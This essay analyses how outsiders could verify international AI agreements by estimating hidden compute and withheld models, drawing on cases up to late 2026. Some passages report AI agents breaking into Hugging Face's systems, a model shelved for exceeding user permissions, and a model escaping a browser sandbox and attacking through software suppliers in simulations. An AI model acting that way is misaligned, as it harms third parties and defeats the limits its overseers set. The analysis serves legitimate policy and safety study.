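Developers of open models probably tune them more to public benchmarks, and Epoch gives this as a reason its own estimate may be too low. But some of the difference may come from the testing. To keep their questions secret, testers often run Chinese open models through outside hosting companies, whose technical faults can lower the scores. An inspectorate could avoid these faults by running the weights on its own machines. But if it used public questions, it might judge a state's model to be several months more advanced than it is.

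None of these measurements, however careful, can reveal what an owner withholds, because they compare released models with released models. Let a be the number of months by which the leader's hidden best is ahead of its released best, and b the same for the follower. Then

true lag = measured lag + a − b

If the measured lag is four months, and the leader has 2.5 months in reserve while the follower has nothing, the true lag is 6.5 months. If the leader still has 2.5 months in reserve but the follower secretly has models a year ahead of its public ones, the true lag is −5.5 months, so the follower is in front. Epoch would measure four months in both cases. It acknowledges that the top closed developers sometimes hold back their strongest models, out of caution or for business reasons, and that the true gap may therefore be larger. That allows for the leader's reserve, a, but not for the follower's,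 b, which is what an agreement's members would want to know about a state they suspected. Epoch's data include one entry marked as unreleased, Google DeepMind's AI Co-Mathematician, but it has no ECI score.

### An owner who gains more from showing than from hiding

Outsiders who treat b as small assume that the follower gains more from showing its best model than from hiding it. That may not stay true even among companies. Buck expects that the pressure to release will weaken if one company gets solidly ahead, for instance because its models speed up its own research. The company could then keep its best models for that research and sell weaker ones.

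Little of the commercial case applies to a state that is breaking an agreement. The state can pay for training out of taxes, so it doesn't need customers. A company's hidden model loses value because rivals catch up, but the state's rivals have agreed to limit their training. If they comply, they can catch up only through better methods, and the hidden model may stay ahead for much longer than seven weeks.

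Releasing a model could also expose a violation, a risk that none of the companies in Epoch's data has faced. A model too strong for the declared compute is evidence of cheating, so the state has a reason to hide it even if it would like the prestige. Meanwhile, it could let its companies publish models that fit the declaration, and these would trail the leaders by an ordinary number of months. A state that complies has much less reason to hold anything back. Estimates based on released models would therefore tend to be about right for states that comply and far too low for states that cheat.

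## The view that released models put no maximum on hidden compute

Testing released models more carefully won't expose a state that shows only models consistent with its declaration. Sceptics accept that released models set a minimum on a state's compute, but conclude that they set no maximum. They think the state's largest training run and its total compute could each exceed the minimum by any factor.

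*The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), a commentary by Acharya and Delaney in the online magazine AI Frontiers, makes this case about companies. Developers use the models behind the well-known chatbots internally for months before releasing them. Acharya and Delaney expect the gap between internal and public models to grow, because AI now helps to write software and do research, and a company that sells its best research tool lets its rivals use it too. Google, for example, encourages its engineers to use a coding assistant that is trained on private company data and unavailable to outsiders. Companies may never release some important systems, and the most capable could become "increasingly invisible both to the public and to policymakers".

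This is a forecast based on incentives, and documented cases of withheld models are a better guide to the size of the gap. The motive applies fairly well to states, but the remedy Acharya and Delaney propose does not. They want the US government to make companies disclose their most capable internal systems, and it has no such power over a rival state unless the rival agrees.

### What Baker and colleagues would check instead

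*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, most at the research institute RAND, applies the sceptical argument to verification. Tests of public products miss large uses of AI that the public never sees, such as cyberattacks, disinformation campaigns or unsafe research. A dishonest owner might also recognise the testers by their questions or internet addresses and feed them false answers, though Baker and colleagues think recognising a test may be difficult. A model's behaviour also doesn't reveal its training history. For example, if a model helps with something dangerous, testers can't tell whether its owner removed the safeguards or they never worked.

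Baker and colleagues would instead account for all large-scale computing, meaning thousands of high-end chips working for several months. States would declare their large data centres and what they use them for. Inspectors would check that the declared uses are real and allowed, that the known data centres do no other large-scale computing, and that the state has no hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips. If all of this is true, the state cannot be committing a large violation.

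None of these checks involves estimating compute from ability. They need to be about equally good, because a state that wants to cheat will target whichever is easiest to evade. Several of the technical methods still need a lot of development. As a supplement, Baker and colleagues consider looking for the economic, scientific or military effects of an undeclared model. They warn that these might appear only after the model has done harm or given the state an unfair advantage, and even later if one organisation uses it only for AI research.

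### The two assumptions behind a maximum

The minimum came from the capability boundary f, the best performance that anyone could get from a given amount of compute. A maximum needs the opposite function. Let h(C) be the worst performance that this particular program would get from a training run of C operations, and suppose that h rises with C. Suppose also that the program holds no model better than the best one it shows, which has capability K. Every run must then satisfy

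h(C) ≤ K

and so the largest run satisfies

C ≤ h⁻¹(K)

The calculation assumes that the program has no better model in reserve and that its efficiency never falls below a known minimum. Estimating a maximum for the program's total compute would also require a limit on the compute it uses for anything other than training the models it keeps.

Outsiders can estimate f from the world's best models, whoever made them. They have no comparable way to estimate h, because it depends on a single program's worst run, and developers seldom publish their worst runs.

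### How much a delay can hide

A program that withholds its newest models has something better in reserve, and how much compute this hides depends on how fast its training runs grow. If the largest run grows by a factor of G each year and the newest public model is L months behind the newest internal one, then

largest hidden run = largest shown run × G^(L/12)

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) gives the growth of the most compute-intensive training runs as 5 times a year. A lower rate of about 3 times a year is also worth trying. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, though this measures growth in spending for all purposes rather than in the operations used for one training run.

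| Delay | Hidden factor at 5× a year | Hidden factor at 3× a year | Largest hidden run if the shown run used 10²⁵ FLOP (5× a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 months | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.4 × 10²⁵ |
| 6 months | 2.2 | 1.7 | 2.2 × 10²⁵ |
| 12 months | 5 | 3 | 5 × 10²⁵ |
| 24 months | 25 | 9 | 2.5 × 10²⁶ |

With the shortest delay, Buck's guess for companies, the hidden run is only 1.4 times as large as the shown one, so people who trust released models as a guide to companies have a reasonable case. With a two-year delay it is 25 times as large, and a state could withhold its models for longer, or for good. The formula converts a delay into a factor, but outsiders can't learn the delay from the released models.

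The table probably exaggerates how fast a secret program could grow under an agreement. Companies reached a growth rate of 5 times a year by buying more chips. If inspectors watched chip production, a cheating state would have only the chips it had hidden at the start, plus any it could smuggle. Its hidden runs might then stop growing after a year or two, at a size that depends on its stock of chips.

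### Large runs that give worse models

A program could show its best model and still conceal its largest training run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI very likely used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, a weaker model it had released earlier. The comparison covers only the final training run for each model.

Until about September 2024, most developers of language models used around 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. New methods for training models to reason then made extra post-training much more useful. Epoch roughly estimates that a developer using these methods could cut pre-training tenfold and still get the same performance. In its example, $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of the new post-training match the performance that previously took $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training. OpenAI could have applied the new methods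 to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but because of competition it had too little time to run the experiments and gather the data this would have required, so it used a smaller model.

As with Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, outsiders know about the larger run only because OpenAI released the model, GPT-4.5. OpenAI might have had a reason to withhold it. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer (*Where have the really big AI models gone?*) that he believes the company thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic. A ministry that had paid for a disappointing run would be unlikely to feel obliged to release the model.

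Epoch expected OpenAI to return to larger runs with GPT-6, so this reversal may have been temporary. But GPT-4.5 was not the only large run to disappoint. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, another very large run, didn't clearly outperform competing companies' best models. In the two and a half years after GPT-4's release, most of the best models used less than 3 times its training compute, while growth of 5 times a year would have multiplied it by about 56.

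Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, measured how much compute efficiency varies between models. They related the MMLU-Pro scores of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 to training compute, release period and developer. The part of a score that these factors don't explain shows how efficient a model was for its developer and period. Among models from ten major developers, one at the 90th percentile used its compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th. On the mathematics test MATH Level 5, the gap was 186-fold.

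If an efficient run needs 10²⁴ FLOP to reach some score on MMLU-Pro, a poor run by the same developer could have used about 41 times as much, or 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, for the same score. An inspectorate that used 41 as the limit of inefficiency would get a maximum 41 times its minimum. That maximum would sometimes be too low, because a tenth of the models were even less efficient. The true spread could be wider, because the data include only released models and developers may have abandoned their worst runs. But some of the apparent waste may come from scoring specialised models on a general test, and a broader set of tests would reduce this effect.

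The same analysis also offers the sceptics' opponents some support. Mertens and colleagues attribute 77% of the performance of the best model in their earliest period to scale, and 88% in their latest. Reaching the top is very hard without a lot of compute, so a top model helps establish a minimum. But a program with a lot of compute won't necessarily reach the top. GPT-4.5, the best model in the latest period, was less efficient by OpenAI's standards than Llama 2 70B, the best in the earliest period, was by Meta's.

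### Compute that leaves no model behind

Some training runs use compute but leave no model to test. A fault may ruin the run partway through, or the result may be so poor that the developer deletes it. If this can happen to a run of any size, h(C) is zero for every C, and the formula for the maximum gives no limit.

Even successful programs spend most of their research compute on work that outsiders never see. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares the cost of the final runs behind released models with each company's total spending on R&D compute. The final runs accounted for 9.6% at OpenAI in 2024, and for 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two Chinese companies that published accounts when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. The rest went to experiments, generating training data, and unreleased models. Total spending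 on R&D compute was therefore about 4 to 10 times the cost of the final runs.

Measured in operations, the multiple is probably smaller, because chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run. Denain and Wu also think each company probably either released its largest model of 2025 or built its private commercial models on the same foundations as its public ones. If so, the hidden part of the companies' research compute went mostly into small experiments rather than one enormous secret model. A state might divide its compute differently, particularly if another country's published work has already shown which methods work.

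A developer's total compute can rise even when the final training run of its released model shrinks. GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, but Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop overall, because OpenAI's spending on research compute grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

Running finished models also takes compute. A hidden data centre might only run thousands of copies of an older model to search foreign networks for weaknesses. This would not change the model's test scores. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's total expenses for 2025 at about $9.7 billion, including $4.1 billion for training. The rest includes salaries as well as the cost of serving customers, so it gives only a rough idea of how much compute goes into running models. Somebody else may also be using a program's chips. SpaceX, for example, rents some of its data-centre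 capacity to other developers, including Anthropic and Google.

### A rough maximum from counting chips

Counting chips avoids both assumptions, because the count is the same whether the owner hides its models or wastes its compute. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, derive a rough maximum this way. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace much of the rest. That would leave on the order of a million chips unaccounted for, and the largest hidden cluster could not be much larger than that.

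Their figure can be converted into training compute. Nvidia's H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak. If a training run achieves 30% of that rate and lasts 90 days, a million such chips would perform about 2.3 × 10²⁷ operations, around five times Epoch's estimate for Grok 4. This does set a maximum, though a very high one.

Searching for data centres could lower the maximum on hidden compute. Satellite images reliably reveal those with more than about 10,000 H100s when nobody has tried to hide them, because their cooling equipment is unusual for buildings of that size. Koopmanschap and Barten say that if a state does try to hide them, outsiders can't rule out sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. How much such sites matter depends on the size of training run that an agreement forbids. In the proposals they survey, the limits range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. On the same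 assumptions about speed, 10,000 hidden chips would pass the lowest limit in about four days, and 100,000 would need around 13 months to reach the highest.

The million-chip figure also depends on what owners do with the chips that researchers have traced to them. Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is, and Epoch's catalogue of data centres covers only 15% of the total. A state could cheat by moving chips it openly owns into a secret building. To rule that out, inspectors would have to see the chips and keep checking that they haven't been moved.

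### How much reassurance silence can give

One can accept all of the sceptics' points and still reply that evidence can be useful without setting a limit. If a state had a large hidden program, it might at some point release a model too strong to have been built with the computing power it declared. Each year without such a release should make a hidden program a little less likely. How much less depends on how likely a state with such a program would be to go a year without one.

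The following numbers are invented. Members of an agreement think there is a 10% chance that a state has a hidden program. If it has none, the probability that they see no surprising model is 0.97, because better training methods or distillation will occasionally make an honest state look suspicious. If it has one, that probability is 0.9.

If 100 of 1,000 such states had a hidden program, 873 of the 900 honest states and 90 of the 100 cheating states would show no surprising model in a year. Of those 963 states, 90 would be cheating, or 9.3%. A year without a surprising model therefore lowers the members' suspicion only from 10% to 9.3%.

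Suppose instead that hiding is harder, and a program stays unseen with probability 0.2. Then only 20 of the 100 cheating states are among the 893 that look innocent, so the probability that an innocent-looking state is cheating falls to 2.2%.

| Suspicion of a hidden program, starting from 10% | Stays unseen with probability 0.9 | Stays unseen with probability 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| After no surprising model | 9.3% | 2.2% |
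| After a surprising model | 27% | 75% |

A surprise is much more informative than silence when hiding is easy. In the left-hand column, it nearly triples the suspicion of a hidden program, although an innocent explanation is still more likely. This justifies asking questions or requesting an inspection, but not making an accusation.

Each additional year without a revealing release lowers suspicion less than an independent test would, because a state that can keep its models secret this year can probably do so next year as well. If the years were independent, five such years in the left-hand column would bring suspicion down to about 7%.

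Baker and colleagues accept that inspectors will never be completely certain, and mention 90% confidence as a level that might satisfy them. The members in the example had that much confidence before they looked at any models. The absence of surprising models raises it to 90.7% if hiding is easy and to 97.8% if it is hard, so it reassures them only to the extent that hiding is hard.

Nobody has a good estimate of how hard it is to hide computing power. *Additional research for Plan A*, which lists open questions about a policy scenario of that name, reports that its team members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain. The number of people who would have to keep quiet makes hiding harder. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to GPT-4 (excluding Microsoft's staff), 529 to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. They think these numbers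 could fall as AI takes over more of the work, though people would probably still have to build and maintain the data centres.

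## How far ahead withheld models have been

Outsiders can't tell from released models how long a program holds back its newest ones, but they have sometimes found out in other ways. The table lists the main cases from 2019 to December 2026 in which outsiders learned, at the time or later, that a developer had a model the public could not use. All the cases involve three American companies: OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

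| Model | First known to exist | Released or not | Length of the gap | How outsiders learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, full version (OpenAI) | February 2019 | Yes, in November 2019 | Almost 9 months | OpenAI announced it |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | Trained by August 2022 | Yes, in March 2023 | 7 months | OpenAI disclosed the training date at release |
| Mathematics-olympiad model (OpenAI) | July 2025 | Not at the time | Several months at least, by OpenAI's own forecast | OpenAI announced its result |
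| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | April 2026 | Only to selected organisations; its successor Fable 5 went public in June 2026 | About 2 months to Fable 5 | Anthropic announced it; some information leaked |
| Models 2, 3 and 4 (Anthropic) | Trained between July and October 2026 | Not by early November 2026 | Over 3 months for Model 2 | Anthropic let outside evaluators see its data |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | August 2026 | Yes, from 3 September 2026 | About 4 weeks | OpenAI warned of its hacking ability |
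| Research version of Claude (Anthropic) | August 2026 | Not by 24 November 2026 | Nearly 3 months or more, if it was one version throughout | Published mathematics |
| Mathematics model (OpenAI) | September 2026 | Not by 24 November 2026 | About 2 months or more | Published mathematics |
| GPT-6.1 Astra (OpenAI) | September 2026 | No; GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November 2026 | 7 weeks to GPT-6.2 | The press and OpenAI reported that OpenAI had shelved it |
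| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 30 September 2026 | Yes, on 13 October 2026 | 13 days | Google announced it |

Most of these gaps are measured from the day the public first heard of the model. Its developer already had it by then, so the real delay was longer, sometimes much longer. For example, GPT-4's gap would be zero by this measure because OpenAI announced and released it on the same day, but OpenAI also disclosed that training had ended seven months earlier.

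METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, investigated Anthropic for 11 weeks with its consent and listed Anthropic's Models 2, 3 and 4 under codenames. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. On 9 November, four days after METR published its findings, Anthropic released the model described in its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). That model may be one of the three, and if it is Model 4, Anthropic released it within about ten weeks of finishing it.

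The completed gaps seem to be getting shorter, from almost nine months in 2019 to four weeks and then 13 days in 2026. Part of this is an artefact, because long gaps that began recently have not ended yet. A model that outsiders first heard of in August 2026 and could use by December had a gap of at most about four months, while one that its owner will withhold for two years still counts as an open case.

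Not every withheld model is a strategic reserve either. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model wasn't good enough at staying within the tasks and permissions users gave it. Google, worried about hackers, first offered Argon only to vetted cybersecurity experts and gave the US government early access, according to Hürriyet Daily News. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) then announced general availability. By 18 November, Google had replaced Argon in its app with a newer mid-range model, according to Jagran Josh's *What is Google Gemini 4 Neon Launch?* (2026). If a company keeps training, a model it withheld may be out of date within two months.

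### Whether the proofs have held up

Two of the withheld models became known through mathematics. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are spread out, was perhaps the most famous unsolved problem in the field. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased version of Claude had improved an older result related to the hypothesis, without proving it. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published what he believed was a full proof, found with Claude. He didn't say which version he had used, as IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* noted, so it may not be the one from August.

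Alpöge released no readable paper, only about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step of an argument. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement on the Lean community blog, certified the proof one day later. Dozens of people had compiled the code successfully. Two independent tools confirmed that its theorem matched the Riemann hypothesis as experts had already written it in Lean, and several independently written checkers accepted the proof. Alpöge says the code also proves the broader generalized Riemann hypothesis, but the statement certifies only the original.

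As of December, the Clay Mathematics Institute had still not decided whether to award him its $1 million prize for a solution. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) also quotes the Oxford mathematician James Maynard, who found it slightly unsatisfying that the proof came from AI and noted that no human yet fully understands it. These reservations concern the prize and the explanation, and there is little reason left to doubt that the proof is correct.

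The evidence for OpenAI's results is weaker. In September OpenAI claimed to have solved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for moving fluids. On 6 October it published 722 mathematics manuscripts from the same unreleased model. The Navier–Stokes proof appeared correct to mathematicians, but they had not fully vetted it by late November, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery*. Many of the manuscripts come with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors.

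A checked proof is unusual evidence about a hidden model because outsiders can verify it without access to the model. But the result also depends on the people involved and how long the model ran. Alpöge had been preparing for the problem since he was a student, and he steered Claude towards the right approach. A timeline quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math's Most Famous Problem?* (2026) suggests they worked on it for about six weeks. OpenAI reportedly spent millions of dollars and used 10,000 AI agents on Navier–Stokes, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

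Neither proof gives outsiders a usable minimum for training compute, because no public model of known compute has done anything comparable.

### What employees told Axios

The broadest claim about withheld models appeared in Axios, an American news outlet, on 24 November 2026. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. They describe unreleased models that are "far more powerful" than the public ones, and say many employees don't think the companies can release them safely. According to the article, recent gains in mathematics, science, cybersecurity and AI research shocked researchers and made the models difficult to control in internal tests.

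People inside and outside AI companies are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Some want to stop training new ones. Another idea is to keep the strongest models internal and give customers access through products for particular fields, such as science or business. Outsiders would then see some of the results but could not freely test the models.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company had delayed pre-training a recent model to improve its security.

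Mills's article gives no measurements of the hidden models, such as test scores, and no estimate of how many months ahead they are. The article is hard to dismiss because it has two dozen sources, and they are closer to the models than any outside critic. But some of them want training to stop, which gives them a reason to emphasize how strong the models are, and all of them may be describing the same two or three systems.

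Three weeks earlier, METR had published a score for one such model, Model 4, as part of its investigation. The score was on AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The Chinese news outlet 新智元's *Anthropic最强Model 4首次曝光！RSI狂飙2倍速* (2026) gives 178.6 for Model 4, compared with 174.5 for Opus 5.5 and 172.5 for Mythos 5.1, two models that Anthropic had already released in some form. Model 4 was 4.1 points ahead of Opus 5.5. If a point on AECI equals a point on Epoch's index, which is only an assumption, that lead is a little over three months of progress at 15 points a year. Buck guessed that the internal lead was 2.5 months.

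A three-month lead is hard to reconcile with "far more powerful". The sources may have had a newer model than Model 4 in mind, or one of OpenAI's, for which no comparable score is public. An average over many tests can also hide a large lead in mathematics or hacking, the fields the sources mention. The tests may also be too easy. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that even public models are becoming harder to measure. Or the sources may have exaggerated. The published evidence isn't enough to tell which of these explanations is right.

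### Delay in months and distance in ability

A model held back for half a year is further ahead of public models when progress is fast. Epoch AI found that the top score on its index rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, roughly 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of about 8 points a year.

Anthropic's own progress may now be even faster. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's finding that the AECI scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). With the same acceleration, scores on Epoch's index would rise by about 28 points a year. The table multiplies each rate by the length of the delay.

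| Delay | Points hidden at 8 a year | At 15 a year | At 28 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 days (Gemini 4 Argon) | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 months (Mythos Preview to Fable 5) | 1.3 | 2.5 | 4.7 |
| 7 months (GPT-4) | 4.7 | 8.8 | 16 |
| 12 months | 8 | 15 | 28 |

OpenAI's seven-month delay in releasing GPT-4 hid about 5 points of progress at the rate of progress then. At 15 points a year, the same delay would hide nearly 9 points, more than the average gap between the best open-weight models and the best closed ones in early 2026.

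The last column is speculative, since Epoch's index of public models shows no such acceleration. METR also warns that AECI may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check.

Withheld models also affect estimates of the rate of progress. Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 for its acceleration, and METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that the company had not released. The blogger thezvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at the public models could still have claimed that Anthropic made a single jump with Mythos and otherwise kept its old pace. So an outsider who calculates the hidden gap from the pace of public models will underestimate it when a program is speeding up.

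A lead in ability also doesn't imply an equal lead in compute. On Ho and colleagues' scale, 8.8 points would correspond to about nine times the training compute if training methods did not improve. But they do improve, and METR is confident that Anthropic's acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. It attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the company's use of AI in its own research, though it considers that figure very uncertain. Someone who learned Model 4's ability and converted its whole lead into compute would probably overestimate the size of Anthropic's largest training run.

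If a state breaks an agreement, how much it hides by delaying a release depends on how fast its hidden program improves. Suppose the agreement slows everyone who complies to 5 points a year, while the hidden program starts level with them and gains 15 points a year. It will be 10 points ahead of the best public models after one year and 20 after two. If the state shows only models comparable to everyone else's, outsiders who use the public rate will think a year's delay hides 5 points when it hides 15.

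### How the models came to light

Most of the models in the table became known because their owners announced them. OpenAI said in 2019 that it was holding back the full GPT-2 for fear of misuse, and it presented its olympiad model as a research success. On 7 August 2026, almost four weeks before it began to release GPT-6 Astra, it warned that it could not rule out that the model had reached the highest level of hacking ability in its safety rules. A state running a secret project in breach of an agreement would have little reason to make such announcements.

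Companies also disclose some things after the fact in the safety documents they publish with new models, whereas a ministry that releases nothing would publish no such documents. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on how the company used the models internally. The card calls GPT-6.2 Astra the first model OpenAI has released to outsiders with a "High" ability to improve AI systems (quoted in thezvi, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). That wording leaves open whether an unreleased model reached that level earlier.

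Results can also become public before the owner is ready. Alpöge wrote that he had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether he could announce the proof, and that "there was a constraint to respect". He published it four days after the last entry in his timeline and one day after Anthropic's shares began trading, saying he could not bear to wait any longer.

Also in November, Anthropic's partner Physical Superintelligence, a start-up, published a proof of a conjecture about the limits of quantum computing that it had produced with an undisclosed Anthropic model. Anthropic would neither confirm nor deny that the model was Fable 5.2, according to Denar's *Anthropic шокираше*.

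A state could classify such work and punish anyone who published it. This would probably be easier with weapons research than with a famous theorem, since most weapons researchers don't expect to publish. Outsiders might still notice the results as unexplained advances, but they would have to guess whether a hidden model was responsible.

An incident can reveal a hidden model without the owner's consent or a leak. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Mills attributes the attack to unreleased models. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't work out until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible.

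The victim noticed an attack, and the public learned of the model behind it because OpenAI came forward. A state could stay silent or blame criminals, and investigators would then need other evidence that a new AI model was involved. Better security also makes such accidents rarer. Bloomberg reports that OpenAI resumed training its most capable systems after cutting off their internet access. A secret project with the same rule would be safer and harder to notice, but it could not stay disconnected forever if its purpose were to attack foreign networks.

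The employees who spoke to Axios took some risk with their careers, but people in a secret state project could face prison and might have no independent newspaper to talk to. Those who did talk would more likely go to a foreign intelligence service, which might keep the information secret. Of the ways the companies' models became known, leaks and incidents are the most likely to also reveal a state's models, but both would be rarer and harder to interpret.

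METR's investigation depended entirely on Anthropic's cooperation. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The public also learned of the findings late. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated AI research, but the review was not published until 5 November, almost four months later.

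### The models that nobody has counted

A record of withheld models includes only those that outsiders discovered, and these are unlikely to be typical. Suppose a developer trains ten models, releases eight after two months, and keeps the other two for two years. The average delay is (8 × 2 + 2 × 24) / 10 = 6.4 months. Until the other two are released, outsiders who hear of models only at release will know of at most eight, with an average delay of two months.

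Members of an agreement would want to know what a program is hiding today, and the error is larger for that question. If the developer keeps training models in the same proportions, the eight short delays in every batch of ten models add up to 16 months and the two long ones to 48. On an average day, three-quarters of its hidden models are therefore ones it will keep hidden for two years, although these make up only a fifth of the models it trains.

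Selection can also make withheld models look stronger than they usually are. A company has more reason to publicise a model that proves theorems than one that disappointed it, and journalists and worried employees also talk about the most impressive systems. The known cases may therefore understate how long developers withhold models and overstate how good a typical withheld model is.

Chinese developers may have withheld models even though none appear in the table. Most of the evidence comes from American companies that announce their models early, invite evaluators, and have staff who talk to American reporters. A government laboratory that does none of these things could have a longer record of withheld models and still not appear in the table.

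METR's work gives some idea of how much a list of unreleased models can grow when outsiders get better access. In August 2026, Anthropic told the public about an unreleased version of Claude that was good at mathematics. METR's November list had three unreleased models from that year and one from 2022. METR knew about them because Anthropic had shared their codenames, so the list was complete only if Anthropic had left nothing out.

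## Whether outsiders can recognise a weakened release

An owner can release a model and still hold back part of what it can do. The owner may block some requests with filters, or give the model less time to work for the public than for its own staff. Customers may also get the full model without the tools that make it effective, or get a smaller, cheaper model from the same family instead. Companies usually say when they do this. Members of an agreement would need to know whether outsiders could recognise a weakened release if the owner didn't disclose it.

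### One model with and without filters

The best-documented case is a model that Anthropic released in two forms, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two states that they have the same trained parameters. Mythos is available only to vetted partners, while Fable is available to everyone but has programs called classifiers that check its traffic for requests about hacking, biology, chemistry, distillation or the development of frontier AI. In Anthropic's apps, a flagged request goes to an older, weaker model, Opus 4.8, and the user sees a notice. Software that calls the model directly gets a refusal with a reason, unless its developer has arranged a fallback. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1, published in September, describes the same two forms.

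Anthropic's scores, in percent, show how much the filters take away:

| Test | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro (repairing software) | 80.3 | 80.0 | 69.2 |
| OSWorld-Verified (operating a computer) | 85.0 | 85.0 | 83.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work) | 88.0 | 84.3 | 82.7 |
| ExploitBench (attacking browser software) | 78 | No score; filters flagged 407 of 410 attempts | 40 |

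The filters barely affect Fable's performance in ordinary programming. In hacking, they hide nearly all of the difference between Fable and Opus 4.8, and Anthropic concludes that the two models are about equally good there. On Terminal-Bench, the filters stopped 20.9% of Fable's attempts, and Opus 4.8 finished them. If those attempts had been typical, the combined score would have been about 86.9. The actual score was lower, so perhaps the flagged tasks were harder than average or the handover hurt performance.

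Someone who saw only Fable's score of 84.3 could not have guessed that the same model could score 88. Two organisations that ran GPT-5.5 on this test with the same configuration got 81% and 83%, so differences in testing alone can account for about half of such a gap.

However, this kind of weakening does little harm to compute estimates. Fable and Mythos share one training history, and a tester who uses only ordinary programming tasks gets nearly the same minimum estimate from either. Judging Fable by a hacking test would be a mistake, because the test would measure Opus 4.8 instead.

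Filters also tend to leave an uneven pattern of scores. Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* reports results from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis for seven models on three security tests. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the best score on one test, 37%, but scored 0% on another, where OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna reached 78%. According to the table, Astra "declined some tasks", as did Anthropic's Opus 5.5, which scored 1%.

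A strangely low score can have causes other than refusal, though. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that on the test where Astra scored zero, GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 29% and the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash scored 74%. It does not explain the difference. A tester would have to read the model's answers to find out what went wrong.

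People with better access saw more of what Astra could do. OpenAI found that the model could break out of a browser's protective sandbox and run commands on the underlying computer, and rated its hacking ability "Critical". Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 63% of the easy challenges in a test against current software and hardware, compared with 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in September that in simulations Astra carried out unauthorised attacks through software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models. For a hacking evaluation in July, AISI used its access as a trusted testing partner to switch off the developers' filters, and it notes that the public doesn't get models without them.

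All these filters are visible to the user, which makes them easy to recognise. Anthropic's first safeguard against using Fable to build frontier AI was meant to be hidden. thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Anthropic's original statement that such safeguards "will not be visible to the user". Fable would have become less effective at the work. Anthropic dropped the idea within 48 hours after angry reactions, and flagged requests now go visibly to the weaker model. Outsiders knew about the hidden version only because Anthropic had described it in the system card, and a state could choose not to disclose such a safeguard.

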